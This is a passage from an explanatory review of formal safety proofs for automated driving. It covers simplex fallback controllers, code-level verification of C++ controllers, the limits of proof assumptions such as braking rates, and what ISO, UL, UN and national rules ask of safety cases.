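| Starting conditions did not hold | 9.4% | 11.2% |

The zeros are encouraging because the theorem doesn't guarantee them. It shows only that at least one permitted sequence of actions reaches the target. However, the proof did not apply to about a sixth of the stretches in the simple simulator and almost a quarter in the detailed one. One reason was that recorded acceleration and braking commands sometimes reached 2.5 m/s², although the model allowed only 1.5 m/s² and the software was set to limit its commands to 1 m/s².

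Ishii checked the recordings afterwards, so the monitor never intervened. The theorem is about path following, and a car that follows its path exactly can still hit another vehicle. In a safety case, the study could help show that the car follows its planned path, but other evidence would have to show that the plan is safe.

### A simple controller that can take over

When a monitor raises an alarm, the car needs a safe action to take. In a *simplex architecture*, a complex controller normally drives the car, and a simple one takes over when a decision module detects that the situation is becoming dangerous. The controller of Leung and colleagues and the fallback system of Pek and colleagues follow similar principles. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) develops a logic for proving that such architectures are safe.

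Eberhart and colleagues' proof treats the complex controller as a black box, so it can be a neural network that nobody understands. Safety depends on the decision module switching to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent a collision. The two controllers might also hand control back and forth forever without completing the manoeuvre. Eberhart and colleagues prevent this by limiting either the number of switches or the time during which switching back is possible.

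They also stack several controllers with different assumptions. In their example, a car has to cross several lanes of traffic and stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder. The first controller provably gets the car there if the other vehicles hold their speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, a second controller no longer aims for the stopping place but keeps the car safe by maintaining the RSS distance to the vehicles ahead. This still depends on the vehicles behind keeping their distance, so it does not solve the problem of a car trapped between two others.

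Eberhart and colleagues write that controllers with logical proofs "never go wrong". That is true in the model, but the icy hill example shows how it can fail on the road. Another weakness is that both controllers may depend on the same sensors. In the attacks that Song and colleagues found, an RSS-based override would probably have prevented the crash into the parked police car, because it uses measured positions and speeds instead of the faulty prediction. It would have helped much less when the adversary blocked the ego vehicle's view, since neither controller would have detected anything there.

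### Proving the code

Of these conditions, mathematics can do most to settle whether the software behaves like the model. Strauss and Mitsch's model lets the controller choose any acceleration within a range. They prove that a specific rule always chooses from that range, and that the Python program they generate from such a rule reaches only states that the model permits. The proof about the program treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact. Hatfield-Dodds says this simplification makes conclusions about large neural networks irrelevant. It matters less for a short formula, where rounding errors are tiny compared with a gap of 83 m. Strauss and Mitsch also mention a standard remedy, calculating with intervals that contain the exact value.

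*Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) checks existing code instead. Its framework, CoCoSaFe, first computes a set of states in which some safe action always exists. A model checker then looks for a state in that set from which the code's output would take the car out of the set within 0.2 seconds. If there is none, the set is an invariant, so the result holds for drives of any length. The model checker also looks for programming errors such as numbers too large for their variables.

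They tested seven controllers written in C++:

| Controller | Purpose | Lines of code | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching proportional | Distance | 10 | Unsafe | 3.0 min |
| Nonlinear | Distance | 15 | Unsafe | 5.1 min |
| Neural network | Distance | 1,672 | Unsafe | 21.4 min |
| Model-predictive | Distance | 5,521 | Proved safe | 6.1 min |
| Proportional-integral | Lane keeping | 8 | Unsafe | 2.5 min |
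| Geometric | Lane keeping | 12 | Unsafe | 4.9 min |
| Model-predictive | Lane keeping | 1,521 | Proved safe | 7.8 min |

The longest program for each purpose was the safe one. A model-predictive controller plans several steps ahead and accounts for the stated limits. The three unsafe distance controllers braked too little when the lead car braked and the gap was short.

The model checker could not handle the neural network within its one-hour limit. Nenchev and colleagues therefore checked the surrounding code with a much smaller network in place of the real one. They checked the real network with Marabou, a verifier built for neural networks, which took about a minute. That network has only 151 parameters, so this result doesn't show that the method would work for the far larger networks that interpret camera images.

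The two proofs also hold only under their assumptions. Both assume perfect perception, and the safe distance controller requires the lead car's acceleration as well as its speed. The assumed braking limits are 2 m/s² for the lead car and 4 m/s² for the ego vehicle. At 130 km/h, the controller's target gap is 1.8 seconds, or 65 m. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² instead, the ego vehicle needs a gap of more than 81 m even if it reacts instantly, so it would crash even though its code has no errors.

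Errors in the model itself, like the one that led KeYmaera X to accept a faulty braking formula, are harder to catch. *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) offers methods for finding them. The thesis also presents a proof of concept for extracting a model from driving software automatically, which would avoid mistakes in translating the software by hand.

### What standards and regulators ask for

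Krook and colleagues note that two international standards for road vehicles recommend safety cases. ISO 26262 deals with faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 with hazards that arise even when everything works as designed. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 lists formal methods as a technique for software architecture and individual software units. It makes no recommendation about using them for the whole loop of sensing, planning and acting, where the behavior of other road users has to be considered.

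ISO 21448 classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as safe or unsafe. Koopman and colleagues describe the aim as enlarging the known safe area. A proof enlarges it directly, within the proof's assumptions, while a search like Acero's turns unknown unsafe scenarios into known ones.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, makes the safety case its central requirement and leaves the choice of methods to the developer. A general UN regulation on automated driving, drafted for adoption in June 2026, also calls for a safety case, along with audits and track and road tests. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to drive safely and legally before the government can authorize it as self-driving. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and since 2021 a federal order has required them to report certain crashes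 involving automated driving. As of 2025, no federal standard required a safety case.

None of these measures requires proof that a vehicle can survive an opponent who may move in any physically possible way, which would be impossible on a crowded road. IEEE 2846 limits the analysis to reasonably foreseeable behaviour, and the careful-driver test excuses crashes that such a driver could not have avoided. ISO 21448 leaves cyberattacks to other standards, but that exclusion does not cover a driver who brakes hard to stage a crash. Staged crashes are common enough to be foreseeable, so a developer who relies on the 83.2 m gap should either show that the vehicle can cope with harder braking or state in the safety case that it may not.
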